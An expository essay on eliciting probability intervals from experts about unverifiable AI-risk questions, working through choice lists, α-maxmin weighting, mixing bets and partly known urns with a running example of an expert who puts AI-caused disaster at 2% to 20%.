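# Eliciting probability intervals from experts on AI questions that cannot be checked

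## What is a probability interval, and when is an AI question unverifiable?

A probability interval is a range of probabilities for a single event, such as "between 2% and 20%". It suits people whose evidence does not support one exact number, which is common in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Elicitation means drawing out a person's beliefs in numerical form. Most elicitation methods ask for one probability, and the best-understood ones reward the person once the outcome is known. For many AI questions, experts cannot honestly give one number, and nobody will learn the answer in time to reward them.

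Suppose a researcher asks an expert for the probability that AI systems will cause at least a billion deaths before the end of 2100. She has reasons to think that 1% is too low and 30% is too high, but she cannot say why 7% would be a better answer than 5% or 12%. The most precise answer she can defend is "2% to 20%". Her interval has a lower probability of 2%, an upper probability of 20% and a width of 18 percentage points. Someone who holds a single probability has an interval of width zero.

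Such intervals already appear in AI evaluation. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. They take this to mean that she believes the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip.

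People also use the word "range" for a credible interval, which concerns an unknown quantity. A forecaster might give a 90% probability that AI systems will first run a company unaided between 2030 and 2055. That is a range of years, and the 90% is a single, precise probability, so the forecaster may have no imprecise beliefs.

The spread of answers across experts measures how much they disagree, not how unsure each of them is. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that in a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group's probability was 0.001 and a concerned group's was 0.25, which is 250 times as high. Answers can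 differ this much even when each person has one exact number in mind. If every member of a panel answered "2% to 20%", the panel would show no disagreement, but each member would still be unsure.

### Sets of probabilities

The standard Bayesian theory of belief gives a person one probability for each event. The rival theory gives her a set of complete probability assignments, or "multiple priors". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee inside one head, whose members each have exact opinions about everything. One member of our expert's committee thinks developers will notice dangerous behaviour early, and puts the probability of the disaster at 2%. Another expects competition to weaken testing, and puts it at 20%. Others give probabilities in between.

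Write C for the set, p for a member of it and E for the event. Then

lower probability of E = the smallest p(E) among all p in C

upper probability of E = the largest p(E) among all p in C.

*Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2026) takes C to be closed and convex. Closed means that the smallest and largest values both belong to members of C. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, so the interval has no gaps.

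The theory of multiple priors is meant for people who have no weights to give for how likely each member of the committee is to be right. If an expert gave equal weight to every value from 2% to 20%, the average would be 11%, and for a single bet she would be no different from someone who simply believes 11%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that a person may see her own mind clearly and still judge that any exact figure would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on her evidence.

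A committee member who gives the disaster 2% gives its absence 98%, and one who gives it 20% gives its absence 80%. The expert's interval for "no such disaster" is therefore 80% to 98%. By this complement rule, each end is one minus the opposite end of the first interval. Her two lower probabilities, 2% and 80%, add up to 82%, which is 18 points short of 100%, and those 18 points equal the width of the interval. For a person with a single probability, the sum is always 100%.

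An interval carries less information than the set behind it. Suppose our expert's interval for the same disaster before 2050 is 1% to 12%, which overlaps with her interval of 2% to 20% for the disaster before 2100. Every member of her committee rates the disaster before 2100 at least as likely as the disaster before 2050, because a disaster before 2050 is also a disaster before 2100. A reader who saw only the two overlapping intervals might think the expert could not say which event was likelier.

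### Known and unknown odds

Evidence that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones goes back to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes his two-urn problem. One urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the other contains 50 of each. A person can bet on red or black from either urn and wins $100 if the ball drawn has that colour.

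People typically do not care which colour they bet on within an urn, but for either colour they prefer the urn with known proportions. No single probability fits these choices. If I would rather bet on red from the known urn, my probability for red from the unknown urn must be below one half. If I have the same preference when betting on black, my probability for black from the unknown urn must also be below one half. But the two probabilities must add to one, because one of the colours has to come up. A set of probabilities removes the contradiction, since red and black in the unknown urn can each have an interval from 0% to 100%.

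How a person bets depends on her ambiguity attitude as well as her interval. This attitude is the weight she puts on the lower probability of winning, with the rest going to the upper one. A person who puts 70% of the weight on the lower probability treats red from the unknown urn as a 30% chance and chooses the known urn. Economists call her ambiguity averse. Suppose both urns instead hold balls of ten colours, in equal numbers in the known urn and in unknown proportions in the other. The known urn now offers a 10% chance for any colour, but she still treats the unknown urn as a 30% chance, so she switches to it. Abdellaoui and colleagues regard it as typical for people to be averse to unknown odds at larger probabilities and somewhat attracted to them at small ones. Many AI disaster questions involve small probabilities, so it would be unsafe to assume that experts avoid bets on them. Two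 experts with the same interval may also bet quite differently, so one choice between bets does not reveal an interval.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Ellsberg pattern is common but not universal, and that some experiments have found it less often than the textbooks suggest. It also reports a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has some advantage over them. An experimenter using urns in a laboratory can try to dispel that suspicion, but it is harder to dispel when an AI company offers an outside expert a bet about the company's own systems.

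### Questions that nobody can settle in time

A payment rule is incentive compatible if a person does best by answering truthfully. Bets can have this property, and so can proper scoring rules, which are formulas that reward a forecast once the outcome is known and give honest forecasts the best expected score. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, argues that methods of this sort beat every alternative whenever the truth is available. The outcome needs only some chance of becoming known. A researcher who collects forecasts about whether ten studies will replicate can keep experts honest even if only one of the ten has a chance of a replication attempt, because a small chance of being scored lowers the expected reward without changing which answer earns the most.

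A question is unverifiable if its answer will not be known, or will be known too late to score or pay the expert. This happens with AI questions in four ways.

Often an AI question is unverifiable because the answer comes too late. Somebody in 2100 will presumably be able to look up whether AI systems do most of the world's paid work, but most of the experts who answer today will be dead by then, and a government deciding on a policy now cannot wait.

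Other questions are about what would have happened under a different decision. Suppose an expert says that requiring licences for the largest AI training runs would probably prevent a serious accident within five years, but the legislature votes the requirement down. Five years later, people can count the accidents that happened without licences, but the number that would have happened with them remains unknown. Lehmann makes the same point about policy advice in general, noting that policymakers are unlikely to see the consequences of the decision they did not make.

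Some questions cannot be checked because their terms are too vague to judge. Honest observers in 2041 might still disagree about whether the answer to "Will humanity lose control of AI by 2040?" was yes. Lohn notes that writers on AI risk leave open how much destruction counts as catastrophic, and suspects that loose terms account for part of the disagreement between experts. The online discussion of *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* includes an extreme example, in which a being that could compute the position of every atom in some future year would still have to decide whether that arrangement was "doom". Better drafting can fix this, though sometimes only by changing the question. Our expert's question specifies a death toll and a date, but people could still disagree about whether AI systems "caused" the deaths.

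In the remaining cases, such as human extinction from AI, nobody would be left to collect a reward for accuracy. Offering one would also distort the forecast. Lehmann compares this with asking an employee for the chance that her firm will go bankrupt next quarter, when the firm itself pays for accuracy after the quarter ends. She can be paid only if the firm survives, so she does best to report a bankruptcy risk of zero. An expert who responded to such a payment would likewise report a 0% risk of extinction, whether she believed it was 2% or 20%.

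A question can belong to several of these groups. The disaster in our expert's question would leave survivors, but a bet on it would pay out decades from now, in an economy where the prize might be worth little.

### One number or a range

Defenders of the single number argue that decisions require one. The usual way to compare policies is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and this calculation needs one probability for each outcome, not a range such as "2% to 20%". Suppose a safety programme would halve the chance of the disaster, and a government thinks it worth the cost only if it removes at least 5 percentage points of risk. The programme is worth the cost if the chance of disaster is 20%, because it removes 10 points, but not if the chance is 2%, because it removes only one. The expert's interval therefore doesn't determine whether the programme is worth the cost.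 An estimate of 7% would have shown that it isn't, because the programme would remove only 3.5 points.

But she would have settled it with a figure she could not defend over 12%, which gives the opposite answer. I think the example is a stronger argument against the single number than for it, because the government at least learns from the interval that its decision depends on something the expert does not know. When every probability in the interval leads to the same decision, the interval is as useful as a single number. For example, if reducing the risk by half a percentage point were enough to justify the cost, the programme would pass at both 2% and 20%. When the decision changes within the interval, the government needs a further rule, such as giving more weight to the upper probability of disaster, and choosing that rule is a matter of policy rather than of the expert's knowledge.

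*Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 Cosmos Institute essay against "P(doom)" (a person's probability of AI catastrophe), rejects the argument that any number is better than none because money has to be allocated somehow. Governments pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability of the next pandemic, and they can favour cheap and reversible measures while they learn more. This is a fair reply to the claim that no decision is possible without a number, but it does not show how a government should divide a budget between AI safety and pandemics. The essay concedes that research findings on individual AI dangers do not show this either.

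The other argument for sharp forecasts is that they can be scored. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. Intervals are at a disadvantage here. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a proof that no continuous scoring rule makes honesty the uniquely best policy for someone reporting a probability interval. But a single probability cannot be scored on an unverifiable question either, so its scoring advantage is limited to the forecaster's record on other questions.

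Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record is much help in judging forecasts of AI catastrophe. They imagine a forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. The example matters most for tiny risks. A forecaster who kept giving 20% to events that happen 2% of the time would look bad after a few dozen results, but no comparable events exist for AI catastrophe.

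Experts have reason to give an interval rather than a single number when evidence is thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who answers 0.75 to a question about the climate in 2080 could not explain why the answer is not 0.7497. A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. I may put heads at 50% both for a coin I have tossed thousands of times and for one I have never seen, but ten tosses would change my mind much only about the second. The complaint about precision also applies to the ends of an interval, since our expert cannot really explain why her lower probability is 2% rather than 1.8%. But she makes a weaker claim than someone who says 7%, so she has less to explain.

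Requiring her to give a single number may also bias it upward. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that under the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, a forecaster with only a range has reason to report its higher end. If our expert reports 20% instead of 2%, she loses about 0.2 points if the disaster does not happen and gains about 2.3 if it does. A forecaster who wanted the best guaranteed expected score over her interval would report exactly 20%, and readers would mistake her upper probability for her best guess.

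None of this makes "2% to 20%" a well-founded answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that forecasters have neither past cases nor a tested theory from which to derive a probability of AI extinction, and this applies to an interval as much as to a single number. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, found substantial framing effects, and it cites a 2023 result in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Experts' answers may vary less, but our expert's interval spans only one order of magnitude, so a differently worded question might have produced an interval that does not overlap with it.

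## Why does one switch point not reveal the interval?

Economists often infer the probability a person assigns to an event from the bets she prefers. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, describes the usual tool, a choice list with 100 rows. Each row offers a choice between a bet that pays $20 if an event E happens and a lottery for the same $20. The lottery's chance of winning is 1% in row 1, 2% in row 2, and so on up to 100% in row 100. Most people prefer the bet at first and change to the lottery further down, so they only need to name the row where they change, which is their switch point. The researcher uses the switch point to fill in the other answers, then draws one row at random and gives the person the bet or lottery she chose in that row.

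Someone who gives E a probability of exactly 7% sees the bet as a 7% chance of $20. She prefers the bet to the lotteries in rows 1 to 6, doesn't mind which she gets in row 7, and prefers the lottery from row 8 onwards. Her matching probability, the known chance at which the lottery is as attractive as the bet, is therefore 7%, the same as her belief.

If she pretends that it is 15%, she takes the bet in every row up to 14. If one of rows 8 to 14 is then drawn, she has a 7% chance of winning when she could have had between 8% and 14%, and she gains nothing in any other row. Lying can only hurt her, but this lie lowers her overall chance of winning by only 0.28 percentage points, worth about 6 cents.

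The argument assumes only that she avoids choosing an arrangement that is worse in some rows and better in none. Healy finds the idea in Leonard Savage's 1954 work, and credits David Grether with first using it to measure beliefs in 1981 and Edi Karni with studying it formally in 2009.

The evidence on whether people answer truthfully is mixed. Healy reports that in his experiment with Alexander Brown, people answered truthfully when each row had its own screen, but not when they saw the whole list at once. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* describes a later experiment in which pairs of people had to agree on each answer by online chat. Coders searched the chats for attempts to game the payment rule and flagged only two of the pairs who used choice lists.

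Healy also warns that the researcher must be able to show, before the experiment ends, whether E happened. That rules out our expert's question about an AI disaster before the end of 2100. But even if a trusted referee could tell her the answer tomorrow, a choice list would not recover her interval of 2% to 20%.

### Why the alternative is a lottery and not cash

If a researcher asked an expert how much cash she would accept instead of the bet, her answer would depend on her attitude to risk as well as her beliefs. Suppose she gives E a probability of 20% and values money at its square root, so that $100 is worth 10 units to her and $4 is worth 2. A bet that pays $100 if E happens has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so she would exchange it for $4. A researcher who divided 4 by 100 would conclude that her probability was 4%.

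A lottery for the same prize avoids this. If u is the value she places on the prize and q is the chance in the lottery, she is indifferent when

0.2 × u = q × u,

so q is 20% whatever u is. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, extend the point to people who do not take known chances at face value, such as those who treat a 1% chance as if it were larger. The same distortion affects both sides of the comparison, and so it cancels as well. What remains in the matching probability is the person's belief and her attitude to unknown odds.

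The prize does have to be worth the same to her whether or not E happens, because the bet pays only if the disaster is coming, while the lottery can pay either way. If the prize were worth half as much when the disaster is coming, someone who gives E a 20% probability would value the bet the same as a lottery with only about an 11% chance of winning.

### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the two ends of an interval as prices for a ticket that pays $1 if the disaster happens, a stake small enough that risk attitude doesn't matter. The lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell it. Our expert would buy at 2 cents or less, sell at 20 cents or more, and do neither in between. Someone with a single probability of 7% has no such gap, because she would buy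 at any price below 7 cents and sell at any price above it.

Selling the ticket for 20 cents leaves her 20 cents richer if there is no disaster and 80 cents poorer if there is one. Paying 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is no disaster has the same result. Her selling price for one ticket is therefore $1 minus her buying price for the opposite ticket, which is the complement rule applied to prices. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, credits a related idea to Smith (1961), who proposed defining a person's probabilities by the range of odds at which she agrees to bet.

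These prices match the ends of the interval only if she is as cautious as the definition requires, refusing to buy at any price that even one member of her inner committee thinks is too high. If she also gives some weight to the members who think the disaster is more likely, she will pay more than 2 cents.

### Two equations and three unknowns

A popular theory called α-maxmin expected utility turns this weighting into a formula, in which α stands for the person's ambiguity attitude:

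matching probability of E = α × lower probability + (1 − α) × upper probability.

At α = 1 she considers only the worst case, as Walley's definition requires. At α = 0.5 she acts as if her probability were the midpoint of her interval.

Suppose our expert's α is 0.8. Her matching probability for the disaster is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056, so in a list with steps of 0.1% she would switch at 5.6%. Someone whose single probability is 5.6% would switch at the same row. So would someone who knew nothing about AI and had an interval from 0% to 100%, if her α were 0.944. We therefore cannot tell these three people apart from the switch point alone.

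A second list, with a bet that the disaster will not happen, distinguishes the three people but still does not reveal the expert's interval. Her interval for "no disaster" is 80% to 98%, so her matching probability for it is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.836. The person with the single probability would switch at 94.4% on this list, and the one who knew nothing would switch at 5.6% again.

To see why, write L and U for her lower and upper probabilities of the disaster. The two matching probabilities are

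m(disaster) = αL + (1 − α)U

m(no disaster) = α(1 − U) + (1 − α)(1 − L).

Adding them gives

m(disaster) + m(no disaster) = 1 − (2α − 1)(U − L).

Our expert's sum is 0.892, which is 0.108 short of 1. This shortfall equals 2α − 1 (0.6) times the width of her interval (0.18). The researcher sees only the product, so a narrow interval with a strong dislike of unknown odds can give the same shortfall as a wide interval with a mild dislike. All the intervals below fit her two answers exactly.

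| α | Lower probability | Upper probability | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 16.4% | 10.8 points |
| 0.9 | 4.25% | 17.75% | 13.5 points |
| 0.8 | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| 0.75 | 0.2% | 21.8% | 21.6 points |

The two answers do fix the midpoint at 11% in every row. They also limit the width, because an interval centred on 11% cannot be wider than 22 points without going below zero. But the lower probability is 28 times as high at α = 1 as at α = 0.75, which matters to anyone deciding how seriously to take the most optimistic reading of the evidence.

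The uncertainty can be greater for events of moderate probability. In an example from Abdellaoui and colleagues, a person draws a chip from a bag of yellow and green chips, and her matching probabilities are 0.66 for yellow and 0.26 for green. Her interval for yellow could be 50% to 90% if α is 0.6, or 65% to 75% if α is 0.9. If α is exactly 0.5, the two matching probabilities add up to 1 whatever the interval's width, so a person with a very wide interval looks as though she holds a single probability.

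Asking about more events does not solve the problem by itself. Each new event adds two equations, one for the event and one for its complement, but also two unknowns, its lower and upper probabilities. The researcher is always one equation short unless she assumes something about how the intervals for different events are related.

Paying for one randomly drawn row can also make the answers less reliable when people dislike unknown odds. Suppose the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to pay our expert for her bet on the disaster or her bet against it. Separately, the bets are worth 5.6% and 83.6% to her, an average of 44.6%. If she considers the whole arrangement before the toss, she sees that she has a 50% chance of winning whether or not the disaster happens, because exactly one of the two bets will win. The pair is then worth more to her than its parts, so she may keep the bets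 in rows where she would otherwise have taken the lottery. Her matching probabilities would rise and their sum would move towards 1, hiding the interval width the researcher wants to find. Healy advises against trusting such lists with people who dislike unknown odds and see the random draw this way.

### Ambiguity indices

*Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced two indices for measuring a person's attitude to unknown odds without knowing what the person believes. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) gave these indices a general theory.

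In the simplest version, the researcher divides the future into three events, exactly one of which will happen. She finds the matching probability of each event and of each pair of events. For a person with single probabilities, the three events average one third and the three pairs average two thirds, whatever her beliefs are, because each event counts once on its own and twice in a pair. Any departure from these averages must therefore come from her attitude to unknown odds. If s is the average for the single events and c is the average for the pairs, the indices are

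b = 1 − c − s

a = 1 − 3(c − s).

The index b measures aversion, meaning how much of her chance of winning an expert would give up to avoid unknown odds. The index a measures insensitivity, a tendency to treat likely and unlikely events too much alike. Both are zero for an expert who assigns a single probability to each event.

Deriving a probability interval from these indices requires the strong assumption that the person's set of probabilities is one exact distribution mixed with total ignorance. She gives the exact distribution weight 1 − ε and allows any distribution for the remaining weight ε. If the exact distribution gives an event probability p, her interval runs from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε. Under this assumption, a equals ε, and Abdellaoui and colleagues give the formula α = ½(b/a + 1) for her ambiguity attitude.

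This assumption gives every uncertain event an interval of the same width, ε, but our expert's intervals differ in width. Her interval for a disaster before 2100 is 18 points wide, while her interval for one before 2050, 1% to 12%, is 11 points wide. Suppose that her interval for a disaster between 2050 and 2100 is 1% to 10%, and that the third event is no disaster before 2100. With α at 0.8, the average matching probability is 29.9% for the single events and 62.5% for the pairs, so b is 0.076 and a is 0.02. A researcher who relied on the assumption would conclude that all her intervals were 2 points wide and that her α was 2.4, which is impossible because α is a weight and cannot exceed 1.

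The researcher could at least tell from the impossible value that something was wrong. In other cases the result might look reasonable and still be false. *Belief hedges* equates the insensitivity index with the size of the set only under this special assumption, though the indices can describe a person's attitudes without it. Abdellaoui and colleagues object to using the indices to find intervals because the assumption starts from an exact distribution, and intervals matter most for people who don't have one.

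### Second-order beliefs

Another approach assumes that the person gives a weight to each possible value of the probability. For example, she might think there is a one-in-ten chance that the right figure for the disaster is above 15%. Her interval is then the range of values that receive any weight. Several mechanisms reward people for revealing such weights. Schmidt mentions one by Subir Bose and Arup Daripa, and Karni's 2017 method, which concerns how likely a person thinks she is to arrive at each possible probability after learning more. Bose and Daripa also adapted Karni's 2009 mechanism to the α-maxmin theory. Schmidt judges that such mechanisms can identify more than his own, but are more complicated or apply to fewer theories of choice.

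People with multiple priors have no weights on those priors to reveal. Abdellaoui and colleagues reject, for the same reason, adapting scoring rules that reward people for stating a range for an unknown quantity. If the probability itself were treated as the quantity, those rules would require the person to hold an exact distribution over it.

They also describe a method by Qiu and Weitzel (2016) that uses a person's beliefs about other people's matching probabilities. It assumes that she is as uncertain about those probabilities as she is about the event. This assumption could easily fail for AI risk. An expert who is sure that the chance of disaster is 1% may know that her colleagues' answers run from almost zero to 50%, and the method would give her a wide interval. Another expert might be unsure about the risk but confident that all her colleagues would switch at 5%, and the method would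 give her almost no interval.

### Letting people report a range

A researcher could also let people mark a range of rows in a choice list instead of a single switch point, as *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) does. If the lottery drawn for payment is better than the top of a person's range, she gets the lottery. If it is worse than the bottom, she gets the bet. If it falls inside the range, a fair coin flip determines which one she gets.

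Such a range may not be a probability interval, because under the α-maxmin formula our expert would not report a range at all. She values the bet on the disaster as much as a 5.6% chance of winning. A coin toss between that bet and a 10% lottery is worth 7.8% to her, so she would rather have the lottery outright. In every other row she also prefers one of the two outright, except where they are equal. Halevy and colleagues make the same point about people who consider only the worst case. Such people report a single number for each bet, and the two numbers add up to 1 or less.

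The range would equal her interval if she instead ranked the bet above or below a lottery only when every member of her committee agreed. She would then prefer the bet to any lottery below 2%, prefer any lottery above 20% to the bet, and have no preference in between. Economists call such preferences incomplete. But the payment rule gives her no reason to report the whole range, because she ranks the coin toss neither above nor below choosing an option herself.

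In the experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Many choices fitted a single probability. The rest almost never fitted the common multiple-prior theories, and often did not fit a much broader class of theories in which people can rank all their options. People tended to take longer in rounds where they reported a range, which suggests they were not just being careless.

This is a problem for any method that depends on the α-maxmin formula, since the formula implies a single switch point. We don't know how far the result carries over to forecasts, because someone comparing two shapes struggles to see a difference that is on the screen, whereas our expert lacks evidence about the future.

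### Mixing bets

Schmidt's "mixing bets" use the fact that people who dislike unknown odds will pay to avoid them. In the simplest version the person chooses among three options for each value of a number q:

- a chance q of the prize if the event happens, and nothing otherwise;
- a chance 1 − q of the prize if it does not happen, and nothing otherwise;
- a chance q(1 − q) of the prize in either case.

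Someone with a single probability never strictly prefers the third option, the mixture, because its value to her always lies between the values of the other two. If q is 0.9, the mixture gives a 9% chance of the prize. Someone who believes the event has an 11% probability takes the bet on it, which by her estimate gives a 0.11 × 0.9 = 9.9% chance. An expert with the interval 2% to 20% who considers only the worst case values the bet on the event at 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% and the bet against it at 0.80 × 0.1 = 8%, so she chooses the mixture at 9%.

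As q varies, she prefers the mixture whenever 1 − q is between 2% and 20%, so her choices reveal her interval exactly. Schmidt proves this for everyone who considers only the worst case. For several other kinds of aversion to unknown odds, the choices give a range that lies inside the true interval but may not cover all of it.

He tried the three options on 43 people, who could win €10. They bet on draws from an urn of 90 balls, knowing that 30 were blue but not how many had dots. About 45% chose the mixture for at least two values of q when betting on a dotted ball. About 15% did so when betting on a blue ball, even though they knew its exact chance, so some of the 45% were probably making mistakes too. The share for bets on another person's choice in a prisoner's dilemma game was almost as high as for a dotted ball, which suggests that unknown odds also matter outside urns.

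If α were 0.8, our expert would choose the mixture only when 1 − q was between 5.6% and 16.4%, and her buying and selling prices would be 5.6 and 16.4 cents. The mixing bets and the prices would therefore both give the narrowest interval in the table, and a researcher who did not know her α would see no sign that it was too narrow. If α were below 0.5, she would never choose the mixture and would appear to hold a single probability.

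Each of these comparisons is between a bet on the disaster and a known chance or a known sum of money. Her α affects the value of the bet but not of the alternative, so it cannot cancel as her attitude to risk does when both sides offer the same prize. α can cancel only if the alternative also has a lower and an upper probability, as a bet on a partly known urn does.

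## How do two linked switch points reveal the interval?

Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill replace the lottery with a bet on a partly known urn. Suppose an urn contains 100 red and blue balls, and the expert knows only that at least 2 are red and at least 80 are blue. Her chance of drawing red is between 2% and 20%, and her chance of drawing blue is between 80% and 98%. Suppose these are also her intervals for the disaster and for its absence. If she treats the unknown balls as she treats her own uncertainty about AI, she will find a bet on red exactly as attractive as a bet on the disaster, and a bet on blue exactly as attractive as a bet on no disaster. A researcher who finds this urn can read her interval from its stated contents.

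The theory behind the method predates it. In *Beyond uncertainty aversion*, Hill (2023) proved that a person's α and her set of probabilities can both have unique values in the α-maxmin theory, which earlier researchers had struggled to show. He did so by adding prospects whose chances are known only to lie within a range.

Hill gives the example of Ann, who can bet on whether the US Federal Reserve will raise interest rates before the end of the year. She would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than bet either for or against a rise. This suggests that she dislikes unknown odds and that the odds of a rise are unknown to her. But she would rather make either interest-rate bet than bet on a second urn, whose 100 balls could be any mixture of red and blue. So she knows less about the odds of a rise than about the odds for the first urn, but more than about the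 odds for the second. Now suppose she knows only that at least 25 of an urn's 100 balls are red and at least 25 are blue. If she is indifferent between betting on this urn and betting either for or against a rise, her interval for a rise is 25% to 75%.

### The matching probability interval

Let r be the stated minimum share of red balls and b the stated minimum share of blue balls. The chance of red then runs from r to 1 − b, and the chance of blue from b to 1 − r. Abdellaoui and colleagues call the range from r to 1 − b the matching probability interval of an event when two conditions hold for the same prize:

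the bet on the event is exactly as attractive as the bet on red

the bet against the event is exactly as attractive as the bet on blue.

Neither condition alone is enough. With an α of 0.8, our expert values the bet on the disaster as much as a 5.6% chance of winning. She would value a bet on red just as much if the urn had exactly 5.6% red balls, or if it had at least 4.5% red and at least 90% blue. Many other urns also satisfy the first condition, but only one urn satisfies both.

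With L and U again standing for her lower and upper probabilities of the disaster, the two conditions are

αr + (1 − α)(1 − b) = αL + (1 − α)U

αb + (1 − α)(1 − r) = α(1 − U) + (1 − α)(1 − L).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes α completely and leaves

r + (1 − b) = L + U.

The urn's interval and the expert's interval therefore have the same midpoint. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

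(2α − 1)(1 − b − r) = (2α − 1)(U − L).

The share of unknown balls is 1 − b − r, and the width of her interval is U − L. If 2α − 1 is not zero, we can divide both sides by it to show that the two widths are equal. Two intervals with the same midpoint and the same width are the same interval, so r = L and 1 − b = U, and the researcher does not need to know α.

The division fails only when α is exactly ½. Our expert would then value the bet on the disaster at 11%, the midpoint of her interval. She would be just as happy betting on red from an urn with 11 red and 89 blue balls, or from one with 78 blue balls and 22 that could be red or blue. These choices would not depend on the width of her interval, so they could not reveal it. Hill notes that for people with an α of ½, partly known urns add nothing to ordinary lotteries.

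For anyone else, a researcher can use the urns to distinguish between people who give the same answers when the odds are known. Someone with an α of 1 and an interval of 5.6% to 16.4% gives the same two matching probabilities as our expert. If a researcher offers both of them the urn with at least 2 red and at least 80 blue balls, our expert is indifferent between each bet on AI and the corresponding bet on the urn. The other person considers only the worst case, so she values red at 2% and blue at 80%, and prefers both bets on AI.

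Once the researcher has the interval, an ordinary choice list also gives α. Our expert's matching probability of 5.6% is 80% of the way down from 20% to 2%, so her α is 0.8.

### Why the two lists must be linked

The researcher could look for the urn with two choice lists. The red list would compare the bet on the disaster with a bet on drawing red, as the number of guaranteed red balls increases. The blue list would compare the bet against the disaster with a bet on drawing blue, as the number of guaranteed blue balls increases. But each list needs a fixed number of guaranteed balls of the other colour. The guaranteed blue balls set the highest possible chance of drawing red, so they affect how attractive the bet on red is.

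Suppose the researcher guesses that the red list should have at least 90% blue balls. The chance of red then cannot exceed 10%, which is half of the expert's upper probability, so the expert needs more guaranteed red balls to compensate. She switches when 0.8r + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.056, which gives r = 4.5%. If the researcher took 4.5% as the expert's lower probability, the estimate would be more than double the true value.

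The mistake shrinks if the researcher uses the answer from each list to set the fixed number in the other. The following figures illustrate the arithmetic, not the procedure used in the experiments.

| Fixed minimum | Switch point |
|---|---|
| Blue 90% | Red 4.5% |
| Red 4.5% | Blue 80.6% |
| Blue 80.6% | Red 2.2% |
| Red 2.2% | Blue 80.0% |

The answers converge to at least 2% red and at least 80% blue, because each error is a quarter of the one before it. In general, each error is (1 − α)/α times the previous one. With an α of 0.6, the factor would be two thirds, and the lists would need many more rounds. With an α of 1, the upper probability has no effect on the choices, so the red list would give 2% immediately, whatever the researcher had guessed for blue. With an α of ½, the errors stay the same size. Below ½ they grow, even though a unique matching urn still exists.

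The switch point on each list must therefore be the fixed number in the other. Abdellaoui and colleagues prove that an urn meets this requirement if and only if it gives the matching probability interval. Suppose a person strictly prefers an urn with slightly more guaranteed red balls to the bet on the event, and strictly prefers the bet to an urn with slightly fewer. She must then be indifferent at the number in between, because her valuation changes without jumps. The same argument applies to blue, and the two indifferences together define the interval.

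### Searching for the urn

The actual procedure begins with pairs of simple choices, because adjusting one list and then the other would be tedious and every small mistake would carry over into the next list. At each stage the person sees one urn. She chooses between betting on the event and betting on one colour, then between betting against the event and betting on the other colour.

Each possible urn is a point in a triangle, with the lowest possible chance of red on the horizontal axis and the highest possible chance on the vertical axis. Fully known urns lie along the diagonal edge, where the two chances are equal, and the completely unknown urn is at the opposite corner. A person's two answers place the urn in one of four regions.

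If she prefers the urn in both choices, her interval contains the urn's. Extra red balls make one bet on the urn better and the other worse, so they cannot be why she prefers the urn both times. If her α is above ½, she prefers it because its odds are less uncertain than the event's. If she prefers the event in both choices, her interval fits inside the urn's.

In the other two regions, she prefers the urn for one bet and the event for the other. If she prefers betting on red to betting on the event, but prefers betting against the event to betting on blue, the urn is too favourable to red. She will give the same answers for any urn whose lowest and highest chances of red are both at least as high, so the search can ignore those urns. If she makes the opposite choices, the search can ignore any urn whose lowest and highest chances of red are both no higher.

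The next table shows how five urns would narrow our expert's interval. The sequence is invented, but her answers follow from her α of 0.8. She takes red when it is worth more than the 5.6% she gets from betting on the disaster, and blue when it is worth more than the 83.6% she gets from betting against the disaster.

| Minimum red, minimum blue, unknown | Value of red | Value of blue | Conclusion |
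|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 50 | 35% | 35% | Too favourable to red |
| 5, 85, 10 | 7% | 87% | Lower probability at most 5%, upper at least 15% |
| 0, 75, 25 | 5% | 80% | Upper probability at most 25% |
| 3, 83, 14 | 5.8% | 85.8% | Lower probability at most 3%, upper at least 17% |
| 1, 78, 21 | 5.2% | 82.2% | Lower probability at least 1%, upper at most 22% |

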